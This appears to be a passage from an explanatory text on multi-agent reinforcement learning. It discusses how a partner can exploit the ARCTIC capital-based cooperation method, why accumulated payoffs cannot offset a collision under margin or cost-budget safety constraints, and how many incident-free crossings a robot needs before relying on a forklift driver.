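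If a partner cooperates for a long time and then stops, each betrayal lowers ARCTIC's capital and makes the agent more likely to defect. An agent with plenty of capital seldom punishes a single defection. But the capital cannot exceed 1 and each betrayal lowers it by 0.25, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the partner can exploit full cooperation for about four rounds before the capital is gone. ARCTIC also doesn't stop a partner from keeping an unfair share indefinitely, as long as the partner always leaves the agent slightly more than the guaranteed payoff. Roman and colleagues also point out that the method needs to know the guaranteed payoff and recognize cooperation, both of which are difficult in larger environments.

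### Why past gains cannot pay for a collision

ARCTIC can tolerate being betrayed because payoffs accumulate. An agent that is 10 points ahead and loses 1 is still 9 points ahead. A margin value depends only on the worst moment, so a thousand crossings with 5 meters to spare cannot offset one collision with the forklift.

A limit on total cost is closer to ARCTIC's accounting, since an agent that has used 5 of its 25 units can still use the other 20. But the remaining allowance only shrinks during an episode, and the extra reward from good cooperation does not raise the limit.

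Evidence does carry over from one crossing to the next. A driver's record can lower the robot's estimate of the chance that the driver will fail to give way, but the collision risk that the robot may accept stays the same. If the robot may rely on the driver only when the chance of such a failure is below one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 crossings without a lapse to establish this with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the driver at the next crossing behaves like the driver at the earlier ones.
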